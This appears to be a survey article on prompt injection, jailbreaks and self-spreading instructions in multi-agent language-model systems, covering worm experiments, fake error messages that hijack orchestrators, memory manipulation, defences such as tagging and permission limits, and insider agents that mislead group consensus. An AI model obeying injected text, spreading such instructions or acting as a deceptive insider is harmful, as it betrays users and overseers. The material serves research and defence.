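# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in multi-agent language-model systems, and randomised smoothing as a defence

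## Agents, injected instructions and robustness certificates

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction instead of treating it as data. Developers increasingly link several models so that one model's output is the next one's input, and a planted instruction or falsehood can pass from each model to the next. Most defences are filters, extra training or limits on what a model may do, and the evidence that they work comes from tests. Randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, comes with a mathematical proof that, under stated conditions, small changes to the input cannot change the result. Researchers are still studying how far such a proof applies when the input is text and when several models exchange that text.

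### Agents and the channels between them

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by reading inputs, calling tools and sending messages. A tool is an ordinary program that the model can run, such as a web browser, a database search or a command line. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which an agent works. The agent receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to run it with. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the agent's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output, and the cycle repeats. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that the system acts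 far more often than people check on it, so a bad step can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose outputs become one another's inputs. In some systems an orchestrator hands out subtasks and collects the results, and in others the agents exchange messages as peers. The simplest arrangement is a chain. Suppose a user asks a chain of three agents to update a software project to the newest version of a library it depends on. The web reader, the only agent that opens web pages, reads the library's documentation and public discussion pages and passes the relevant text to the summariser, which turns it into a short list of changes. The coder, the only agent that can change anything on the user's machine, then edits the project's files and runs commands, including commands that install other software.

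Text reaches these agents in several ways:

- Messages: the summariser sends its list to the coder.
- Shared history: many systems keep one transcript for all agents, in which case the coder sees the raw web text as well as the summary.
- Memory: an agent stores notes that outlast the session, for instance which download site the project trusts.
- Tool outputs: web pages, files, and the error messages that commands return.

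Injected text that an agent stores in memory can do damage much later than other injections. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by Forcepoint, a security vendor, using a travel assistant with no direct internet access. A separate browser tool fetched pages for the assistant and extracted all the text, including text hidden from human visitors. The assistant stored the hidden text as a useful fact, and when a user later asked for travel advice, it recommended the attacker's fake provider.

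### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose an attacker wants to get a package he controls added to the project, and posts a comment on the library's discussion page that looks to a human reader like a tip from another user. The web reader copies the comment along with the rest of the page, the summariser lists the package among the required changes, and the coder installs it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker had no access to the system and only wrote something that the system would later read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, if the developer had offered the three agents as a public service and restricted the sites the web reader may open, a visitor might enter text that overrides the restriction.

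The coder never saw the discussion page. It received the summariser's list, which was in the usual format and did not show which line came from a stranger. Some injected instructions also tell an agent to repeat them in its own output. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) classify these self-replicating prompts by how they spread.

A model that resists direct injection can still be vulnerable to indirect injection. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks in the chat, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

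A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. For example, a user who asks the coder for malicious software under a fictional pretext is attempting a jailbreak. The user can type this request directly, without planting instructions in a web page.

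The planted comment is different because it contains no request that a model would normally refuse. Installing packages is the coder's job. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built their test scenarios on this principle in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In one, an agent sorts a user's email, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Marking email as read is harmless almost everywhere else, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection here.

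An attacker can also combine the two attacks. If he wants the coder to write something destructive, the planted comment must also overcome the coder's refusal training, so he puts a jailbreak inside the injection. Someone who jailbreaks the web reader can also have it write manipulative messages, which then reach the summariser as injections.

### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

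Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever arrives in the field as a value. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this remedy does not work for language models. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can label web text and tell the model to treat it as data, but the labels are tokens too. The model may have learned to respect them, but nothing in its design forces it to. Wang and colleagues also attribute prompt injection to the lack of an enforced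 barrier between the developer's rules, the user's request and outside web pages, which share one context despite having different levels of trust.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the problem a formal measure. They treat a model g as a function with two slots, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d a piece of data, and x a probe, which is a short request that could stand in either slot. The separation score is

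sep(g) = E [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two output distributions are, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. The score is zero for a model that joins the two slots, because it behaves identically in both cases, and should be high for a model that never follows instructions in its data slot.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, so Zverev and colleagues chose probes with a telltale one-word answer. In one test item, the model must judge the sentiment of a business text that contains an inserted question asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text to judge. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered in the data slot, counting only those it answers in the instruction slot.

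Without countermeasures, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 test items. Zverev and colleagues concede that the test is somewhat unfair, because none of the models had a real slot for data. The data went in the user's turn instead, and developers train models to respond to users. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test items. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

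Those models are now old, and recent ones resist injection far better. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is still unknown whether better training can ever create a firm boundary. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed, while Zverev and colleagues point out that experiments cannot prove that creating one is impossible.

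### Attack success rates and adaptive attackers

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of this in its final answer to the user. The other nine required only one of the two. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and they made only 67,634 submissions. The success rate per submission was 12.8%.

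Real attackers can also try again. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

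An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence, whereas a static test replays a fixed collection of known attacks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, while Anthropic published a success rate of 31.5% for an attacker that adjusted to the model's behaviour in 129 browser environments. VentureBeat noted that these figures are not directly comparable.

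Two careful tests can rank the same models differently. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 gives the 31.5% as the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, all with extended thinking. In the results that Schneier quotes, Opus 5 does better than Sonnet 5, with rates of 2.0% and 5.9% respectively within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for Opus 5 across the 129 browser scenarios. That result comes from the developer's own test and presumably includes the model's safeguards, since the model alone let some attacks through.

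An empirical defence is one supported only by such tests. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 of them, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with over 500 human participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Static attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

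### Certificates and the idea of smoothing

A defence that has survived many attacks may still fail against a new one. A certificate rules this out for a limited class of changes by proving that, for one given input, no change within a stated limit alters the answer. Nasr and colleagues describe the parallel in cryptography, where a formal security property covers every attacker who satisfies certain assumptions. A certificate for the summariser might cover every replacement of up to three words on a particular web page. It would hold whichever words the attacker chose and however long they searched, but it would not cover an attacker who adds a whole comment. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a summariser that misreads the original page can be certified to give the same wrong answer when the page is changed within the limit.

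Randomised smoothing produces certificates by running a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combining the answers. Suppose the summariser has to decide whether a page calls for a new package. The procedure makes a thousand copies of the page, blanks out most of the words in each at random, asks the model about each copy and takes the majority answer. An attacker who has replaced three words can influence only the copies in which at least one of those words remains. The other copies are the same as those the clean page would have produced. The attack can therefore change only a limited share of the votes, and the winning answer still wins if its lead is larger than the attack can remove. The proof applies only to the whole voting procedure, called the smoothed model, and not to the original model, called the base model. Smoothing requires a thousand runs instead of one, on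 text with most of its words missing. It also needs answers that can be counted, so it suits yes-or-no decisions much better than writing code.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A laboratory attack shows what is possible in the set-up the researchers chose. Participants in the contest could see the conversation where their text would be inserted and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as real-world frequencies. Calling the rates an upper bound is still too strong, because a more skilled or better-funded group might have done better than these 464 people.

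Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and Forcepoint found instructions aimed at AI agents on public web pages, some pranks and some attempts at fraud. These findings show that people plant such text. Showing harm would require an incident in which an agent obeyed the instructions, and estimating how often that happens would also require knowing how many agents read the same pages and were unaffected.

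A theorem about robustness applies only when its assumptions hold. If a theorem assumes that an attacker changes at most three words, it is still true but does not cover an attacker who writes three paragraphs. The proof cannot establish whether the assumptions fit a given system, so that has to be checked in the system itself.

A test shows how a defence performed against the attacks tried, and a large set of attacks may contain little variety. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but a reworded copy would pass that filter. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. Test results also become outdated as attackers and models change. Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, has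 repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

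## Laboratory tests of instructions that spread from agent to agent

An injected instruction spreads when the agent that reads it copies it into something another agent will read. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, compared such prompts to worms, the programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. They had an assistant read a mock email that told it to send the same message to all of the user's contacts, and the assistant prepared the emails. This test covered a single step, while later experiments measured how many times an instruction can be passed on and how fast it spreads through a group of agents.

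### Prompt Infection in a chain of agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, wrote an instruction that could travel through a whole chain of agents. It has four parts:

- Hijacking: text that makes an agent drop its assigned task.
- Payload: the jobs the attacker wants done, divided by role. A database agent might have to fetch customer records and a coding agent to send them out.
- Shared data: a set of notes that travels with the instruction, to which each agent adds what it has found.
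- Self-replication: a direction to repeat the whole text in the agent's output, which is the next agent's input.

In the chain of web reader, summariser and coder, each agent normally applies a different function to its input, so the system computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) for a web page x. An infected agent instead reads the attacker's text, does the job the text assigns to its role, updates the notes and passes everything on. Lee and Tiwari call this recursive collapse, because one function, applied repeatedly, replaces the three different ones. The last agent can leave out the copying step, so the user sees a scam or a harmful link but not the instruction behind it.

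In the test systems, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and further agents with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer then worked on the result. All of them ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer OpenAI models have long since overtaken. Lee and Tiwari combined 120 user instructions they had written with attack phrases for scams, malware and manipulated content, which gave 360 pairs. They counted an attack as successful if the final agent produced the malicious output and concealed the instruction. For data theft, they made up a file of personal records. The theft required at least three agents: one to read the injected document, one to fetch the records and one to write the code that sends them to the attacker.

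Lee and Tiwari also varied what the agents could see. Under global messaging, every agent reads the complete message history, while under local messaging it reads only part of the history, from the agents before it. Their baseline was an injection that did not replicate itself and told the first agent to output a command for the second.

Under global messaging, for every goal except data theft, the self-replicating version had a 13.92% higher success rate than the baseline with GPT-4o and was 209% more effective with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gain with GPT-4o was probably modest because agents with a full shared history can read the command without another agent copying it. For data theft, self-replication helped in systems of three agents, but the baseline did better by an average of 8.48% in larger systems. Lee and Tiwari suspect that copying a long text while also fetching and forwarding records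 gave each agent more chances to make a mistake.

Local messaging lowered the success rate of self-replicating attacks by about 20%. It had a far larger effect on the baseline attack, which does not replicate itself. The baseline rarely got past two agents, because the second agent carries out the command but its output contains no instruction for a third.

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attacks better overall than GPT-4o. To find out why, Lee and Tiwari sorted the failed attacks by cause. They write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%. These percentages come from a chart of reasons for failure and only make sense as shares of the failed attacks, so they don't show that GPT-4o was the safer model. If GPT-4o had ignored 66% of all attacks, at most 34% could have succeeded, but *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov,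 2025) puts the success rate of these attacks on GPT-4o at over 80%. With a failure rate of 20%, GPT-4o would have ignored about 13% of all attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored at most 9%. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed because it mishandled the task: it did nothing, returned an error, copied the text incompletely or mixed it up with the user's request.

Lee and Tiwari conclude that a stronger model is not necessarily safer, because once it accepts an attacker's instructions, it carries them out more precisely. This is a fair reading of their results, but two models from the same company don't establish a trend. More recent models are stronger and much better at refusing injected instructions.

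### The arithmetic of a chain

If an instruction has to pass through n agents in a row, and each hop succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per hop | 2 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

If each agent passes the instruction on with probability p, the instruction makes an average of p/(1 − p) successful hops before the first failure, which is nine hops at 90% and four at 80%. Long chains protect a system quite well unless copying is almost perfect. This formula fits local messaging, where the attack ends as soon as one agent fails to pass the text on.

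When agents share a message history, an injected instruction doesn't have to survive every hop, because an agent late in the chain can read it directly from the transcript even if every earlier agent ignored it. If each agent that reads the instruction obeys independently with probability q, the last agent obeys with probability q however long the chain is. The probability that at least one of n agents obeys is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises with n. With q = 30% and five agents, it is 83%, whereas an instruction that had to survive five hops at 30% each would get through 0.2% of the time. Each agent the developer adds therefore helps an attacker who needs only one agent with the right tools to obey. Data theft needs several particular agents to obey, so its probability is still a product, but only over those agents rather than the whole chain.

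The assumption of independent hops is also doubtful. Agents in one system often run on the same model, so a text that one of them copies faithfully will probably be copied by the next. Suppose half of all attack texts always replicate on a given model and the other half never do. Half of the attacks would then survive five hops, but the formula would predict only 3%, because the average success rate on a single hop is 50%. Researchers therefore have to test long chains directly, since a success rate measured on one hop is a poor guide to them.

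### A worm for email assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested a self-replicating prompt on email assistants in chains of up to 20 hops. The assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Before writing a draft, they search the user's past emails for similar ones and add them to their context. The attacker sends one email containing the prompt, and the recipient's assistant stores it. When the user later asks for a draft on a related subject, the search may retrieve the attacker's email. The prompt then makes the assistant copy private details from the other emails in its context into the draft, along with the prompt itself. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle repeats.

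The attacker does not receive the private details, which go to whomever the user was writing to. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing users or spreading spam. They call the attack zero-click because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the application must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically, and that the experiment showed the attack was feasible but did not involve public email systems.

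Cohen and colleagues built a test assistant on Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave it emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are now a standard research dataset. Each employee's database held 100 real emails and the worm. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails for each draft, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts contained both private data and an exact copy of the worm's prompt. Drafts written from a subject line alone did so less often, because the search found the worm less often.

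Retrieval limited the spread more than copying did. The worm opened with ordinary text so that it would resemble other emails. When the search returned 70% of the database, it found the worm 77.1% of the time if that text was a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron, and 19.5% of the time if it was a general message of thanks. An attacker who knows the target organisation can thus make the worm easier to find. However, 20 retrieved emails were a fifth of each database. In a real mailbox with tens of thousands of messages, the worm would have to rank above many more emails to be among the 20 retrieved, and the 20% success rate would probably fall.

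To test how well the prompt survived repeated copying, Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm down each line, this time placing it in the context at every hop. Up to the 11th hop, more than 90% of outputs still contained the exact prompt and some private data. That is a success rate of about 99% per hop. If that rate had held, about 83% of outputs would still have contained both at hop 20, but the actual figure was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the assistant had in its context. Success also varied by model, staying near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro by the last hop.

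A worm that copies itself exactly is easy to detect. Cohen and colleagues wrote a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that measures how closely an assistant's output resembles its input. In tests that included jailbreak commands and emails the filter had not seen before, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless messages. If a worm's instructions made each assistant reword them, the output would resemble the input less, but parts of the instructions could be lost.

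### Spread through a population

Agents that talk to many others can spread an instruction even if many of their attempts fail. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o, in which random pairs held conversations. One agent started out infected. The number of infected agents grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained, a pattern called logistic growth. Infecting every agent took 4.7 turns on average in the town of 10 and just under 11 turns, a little more than twice as long, in the town of 50.

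The instruction kept spreading only because it also manipulated the agents' memory. Before speaking, an agent retrieved the three memories with the highest combined score for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated the plain attack text 1.94 on average, but when Lee and Tiwari added a sentence aimed at the rating model, the average rose to 10. Each retrieval also reset the recency score, so agents kept retrieving a text with a high importance rating. Without the added sentence, the infection disappeared after three turns.

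In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked out when an infection of this kind dies out. Their agents can process images, and each keeps an album of those it has recently seen. In every round the agents pair up at random, one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner picks an image from its album and sends it with a question, and the answerer stores the image. The attacker alters one image so that agents tend to pick it and respond to it with harmful text.

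Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the probability that a carrier passes it to an answerer without it, and γ the probability that a carrier loses it during a round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. Each of the N/2 conversations creates a new carrier with probability β c(1 − c), since the questioner must have the image and the answerer must not. From one round to the next, therefore,

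c(t + 1) = (1 − γ) c(t) + ½ β c(t) (1 − c(t))

While c is small, 1 − c is close to 1, so the share of carriers is multiplied by about 1 − γ + β/2 in each round. This share grows if β is greater than 2γ and shrinks if β is less. Gu and colleagues show that the infection also dies out when β equals 2γ. If the share grows, it approaches 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β = 80% and γ = 10%, three quarters of the agents end up as carriers.

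The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N. If every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. A defence can let some transmissions through as long as it lowers β to 2γ or below. Gu and colleagues call such a defence provable, but the proof is about the equation, which assumes that any agent may meet any other and that β and γ stay constant. They leave open how to design a practical defence that reaches the threshold.

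In simulations with up to a million agents running on the open model LLaVA-1.5, nearly all agents had produced the harmful text before round 32. Gu and colleagues describe the attack as starting from a single agent, but to save computation they placed the image with 1,024 agents in the million-agent run. By their own formula, a single starting agent would have needed up to 14 more rounds even under ideal conditions. This doesn't change their conclusion, but the 32-round figure does not apply to an attack that starts from one agent. Smaller albums raised γ and slowed the spread. With two images per album instead of ten, it took about 23 rounds instead of 17 or 18 for 90% of 256 agents to be producing the harmful text at the same time.

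Some of the weaker images kept circulating but stopped producing the exact harmful text as the conversations changed. Written instructions infected no agents, whether Gu and colleagues put them in a message or in an image. LLaVA-1.5 may have been too weak to follow and repeat a long instruction. The altered image had the advantage that Gu and colleagues had optimised it by computer against the model that the agents used. When half of the agents ran on another model, InstructBLIP, they optimised the image against both models and again infected almost every agent.

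### Hijacked orchestration

An attack can also reach a powerful agent without any agent copying it. Triedman and colleagues attacked systems in which an orchestrator decides after each step which agent should act next. The orchestrator relies on metadata (status reports and error messages), and the attack was a false error message. In one example, the user asks to see a file. The file agent opens it and finds an apparent security error saying that the file can only be read by running it as a program. The file agent reports this, and the orchestrator tells the coding agent to run the file to fulfil the request. The program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

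Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who has none. The file agent accurately reports what it read, and the orchestrator looks for a way around an obstacle, a behaviour that makes it useful on ordinary tasks.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, running each variant ten times. A malicious web page led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of cases, averaged across models, and in every case for one combination of model and framework. These averages need some caution because at least one of the numbers reported for AutoGen's round-robin mode, in which agents act in a fixed order, must be wrong. The reported average is 58%, which is lower than the rates for all four models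 (60%, 73%, 73% and 100%).

When users asked for the malicious program directly, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the false error message was on a web page, the same model ran the program in 58% to 90% of cases, depending on the framework. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the program, but the file agent then wrote one with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. Testing each agent separately for refusals would not have revealed this.

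Ordinary indirect injections succeeded 0% or 1% of the time against these systems. Triedman and colleagues take this as evidence that their attack exploits a new weakness. However, they took the ordinary injections from three existing templates, while they designed their own error messages for these systems. Lee and Tiwari's results suggest that an injection written for several agents would have done better than the templates.

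### Defences between agents

Lee and Tiwari proposed a simple defence called LLM Tagging, which puts the sender's name in front of every message from an agent. The coder, for example, can then see that a list comes from the summariser and not from the user. Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%, so an agent may still follow the instructions in a message even when it knows who sent it.

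Combining defences worked much better. Tagging combined with marking, which inserts a special symbol to set agents' messages apart from the user's, stopped every attack. When tagging was combined with a warning never to modify the user's instructions, 3% of attacks succeeded, and when it was combined with wrapping agents' messages in repetitions of the user's request, 16% did.

But marking alone had also stopped every attack at first. Lee and Tiwari then put a different character between the words of the attack, and 76% of attacks succeeded. Since one handmade change was enough to do this, marking combined with tagging needs a much harder test before its perfect score can be trusted, such as the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used against similar defences.

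Other defences restrict the system instead of adding text for the model to interpret. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system. Three go through the user's input, four through tool outputs and four through messages between agents. The other three manipulate the orchestrator, so that a bad decision passes to the agents below it. In one scenario, a compliance agent reads an injected instruction to approve all requests, and the orchestrator forwards the approval without checking it.

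Paul and Nandy tried all 14 on a system with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Four of the six agents could be made to exceed their role in at least one way, even though their system prompts contained rules against it. Injection through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts. Across all attacks, the success rate was 31.2%, and it fell to 4.2% with four controls in place:

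- Signed messages with a record of where their content came from, which reduced successful injection between agents by 91%.
- Cleaning of text whenever it enters or leaves an agent, which reduced successful injection through tool outputs by 78%.
- Tool access limited to what each role needs, which removed all the ways in which an agent could gain extra powers.
- Monitoring for unusual message patterns, which caught 84% of the attacks that went through the orchestrator.

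The limits on tool access are the most dependable of the four controls. A coder without permission to install packages cannot install the attacker's package, however persuasive the request. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. A summariser fooled by an injection still signs its misleading list, so the receiver has to use the record of origins to distrust text that came from a public web page. Cleaning and monitoring both have to recognise an attack to stop it. If cleaning cuts the 43% success rate by 78%, about 9% of injections through tool outputs still work. Paul and Nandy also report that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85% of the time against defences that rely on a single mechanism. The 4.2% figure covers only the 14 known attacks, and attackers who design new ones around all four controls may do better.

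### Spread in newer agent software

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 in systems the researchers had built themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked an unmodified version of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source assistant that runs continuously on the user's own computer. A message causes the agent to write the attacker's instructions into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The agent then carries out the instructions after each restart and passes them to other agents in shared chat channels.

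In 2,250 trials with five models on a private network, 63% of attacks succeeded. A trial could include several attempts and persuasive follow-up messages, so this is not the success rate of a single message. An infected agent could pass on the instructions by sharing a link to them, recommending an add-on that contained them, or typing them out in full. Attacks through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%. Chains reached up to five hops, and they broke mainly where agents had to type out the text, because the models changed the wording. Links and add-ons keep the attacker's original intact because the agent passes on only a pointer to it. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

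Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, produced three-hop chains of infection within each of three agent frameworks, and also from one framework to another. They have not named the frameworks, to give the maintainers time to fix them. The agents in these systems run at regular intervals and read a file of pending tasks. Once the attacker's text is in that file, it spreads without any human action, and its speed depends mainly on the length of the interval. Blocking messages stopped the spread but left the first agent infected, while blocking file writes had the opposite effect. Every attack succeeded on both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Zha and Wang infer that the weakness lies more in the software's design than in the model. Two small models from before 2026 are weak evidence for this, particularly as Zhang and colleagues found large differences between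 the five models they tested.

Zha and Wang also prove that a set of rules would prevent this kind of worm. Under these rules, the software labels all outside text as untrusted, along with everything an agent writes after reading it. The software does not load an untrusted file into an agent that can still take risky actions, and it blocks those actions for any agent that has read untrusted text. The proof holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, but it assumes that the labels are complete and that only an outside check can remove them.

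Zha and Wang count sending a message to another agent as a risky action. On a strict reading, the web reader could not send anything to the summariser after opening a public page unless an outside check had first cleared the text. They report that ordinary work continued in their tests, but a system whose main job is to read web pages and pass on the contents would depend heavily on that check.

The most recent measurements come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026). The assistants in this experiment belong to different people and cannot contact one another. They read and write documents only when their users ask them to, and the users exchange the documents. An assistant that reads an infected report stores the attacker's instruction in its memory and later adds it to a new document, which another user's assistant then reads. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80%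 of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, with chains of up to eight hops.

Under human supervision, an AI system developed a separate attack text for each target model. It tested versions in practice simulations and studied where they failed. The final version then had to work with goals and documents not used in the search. The results therefore show what attackers can achieve if they can rehearse against the same model.

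The more documents assistants share, the less reliable an attack has to be to spread. Assistants received an average of 4.6 documents from others in the busiest simulated workplaces and households, and 1.2 in the quietest. Each delivery also has a sender, so assistants sent the same number on average. Ignoring timing and repeated deliveries to the same person, an infected assistant that sends 4.6 documents will infect more than one other if at least 22% of those documents infect their recipients. With 1.2 documents, the share has to exceed 83%.

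The main version of the attack also relied on a web service run by the attacker. The instruction told each assistant to send new documents to this service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full instruction and returned them. Each assistant only had to retain the goal and a short direction to use the service, so copying errors did not build up from one assistant to the next. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block access to the service. The assistants would then have to reproduce the whole instruction themselves, and they tend to shorten it, reword it or leave parts out each time.

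## Laboratory tests of agents that lie to the others

An attacker who controls one agent in a group can have it join the discussion like any other member and mislead the others by reporting a false number or arguing for a wrong answer. Researchers call such an agent an insider. Its messages contain no commands and don't need to be copied by other agents, so a filter that looks for injected instructions or repeated text won't detect them. Researchers have tested insiders in groups that must agree on a number and in groups that debate a question with a known answer.

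### Agreeing on a number

In a consensus task, agents exchange values or answers until they agree. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 100. In every round, each agent saw the others' numbers, briefly explained its reasoning and chose a new number. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and received no advice on how to reach agreement. Most of the time they moved to the average of all current numbers, so groups usually settled near the average of their starting numbers.

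In some runs, a single agent misled the group. One agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81 and went there itself, and the others gradually followed. Agents prompted to be stubborn pulled the rest towards their own numbers. With several stubborn agents, the group could split into clusters that never merged.

Averaging gives a stubborn insider a great deal of power. Suppose three honest agents always move to the average of all four numbers, while the insider always reports the number a. If m(t) is the average of the honest agents' numbers in round t, then

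m(t + 1) = (3 m(t) + a) / 4

The distance between the honest agents' average, m, and the insider's fixed value, a, shrinks by a quarter in every round. If the honest agents start with an average of 7 and the insider stays at 20, their average reaches 16.9 after five rounds and 19.3 after ten. With n agents in total, the distance shrinks by a fraction 1/n per round, so a larger group slows the insider down but doesn't stop it.

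The honest agents in this example agree with one another from the first round on, but they move towards the insider's number. An insider can therefore try either to steer the agreement or to prevent it. The experiments with trained insiders measured only whether the honest agents settled on the same number, so a group that settled on the insider's number counted as a success.

### Insiders that prevent agreement

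*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used numbers from 0 to 20 and allowed ten rounds. Three honest agents ran on GPT-4o, each prompted to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral. Each of the ten possible combinations of these personalities played 50 games against every type of insider.

One insider was a language model prompted to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Sun and colleagues trained another by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. To avoid running GPT-4o for every practice game, they first trained a small network on 1,000 recorded games to predict the honest agents' moves, then trained the insider against it. The trained insider chose only its number, and a fixed template supplied the words.

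| Insider | Games ending in agreement | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (a fourth honest agent instead) | 95% | 4.32 |
| Prompted | 86% | 4.56 |
| Trained, knows the personalities | 83% | 4.91 |
| Trained, infers the personalities | 84% | 4.85 |

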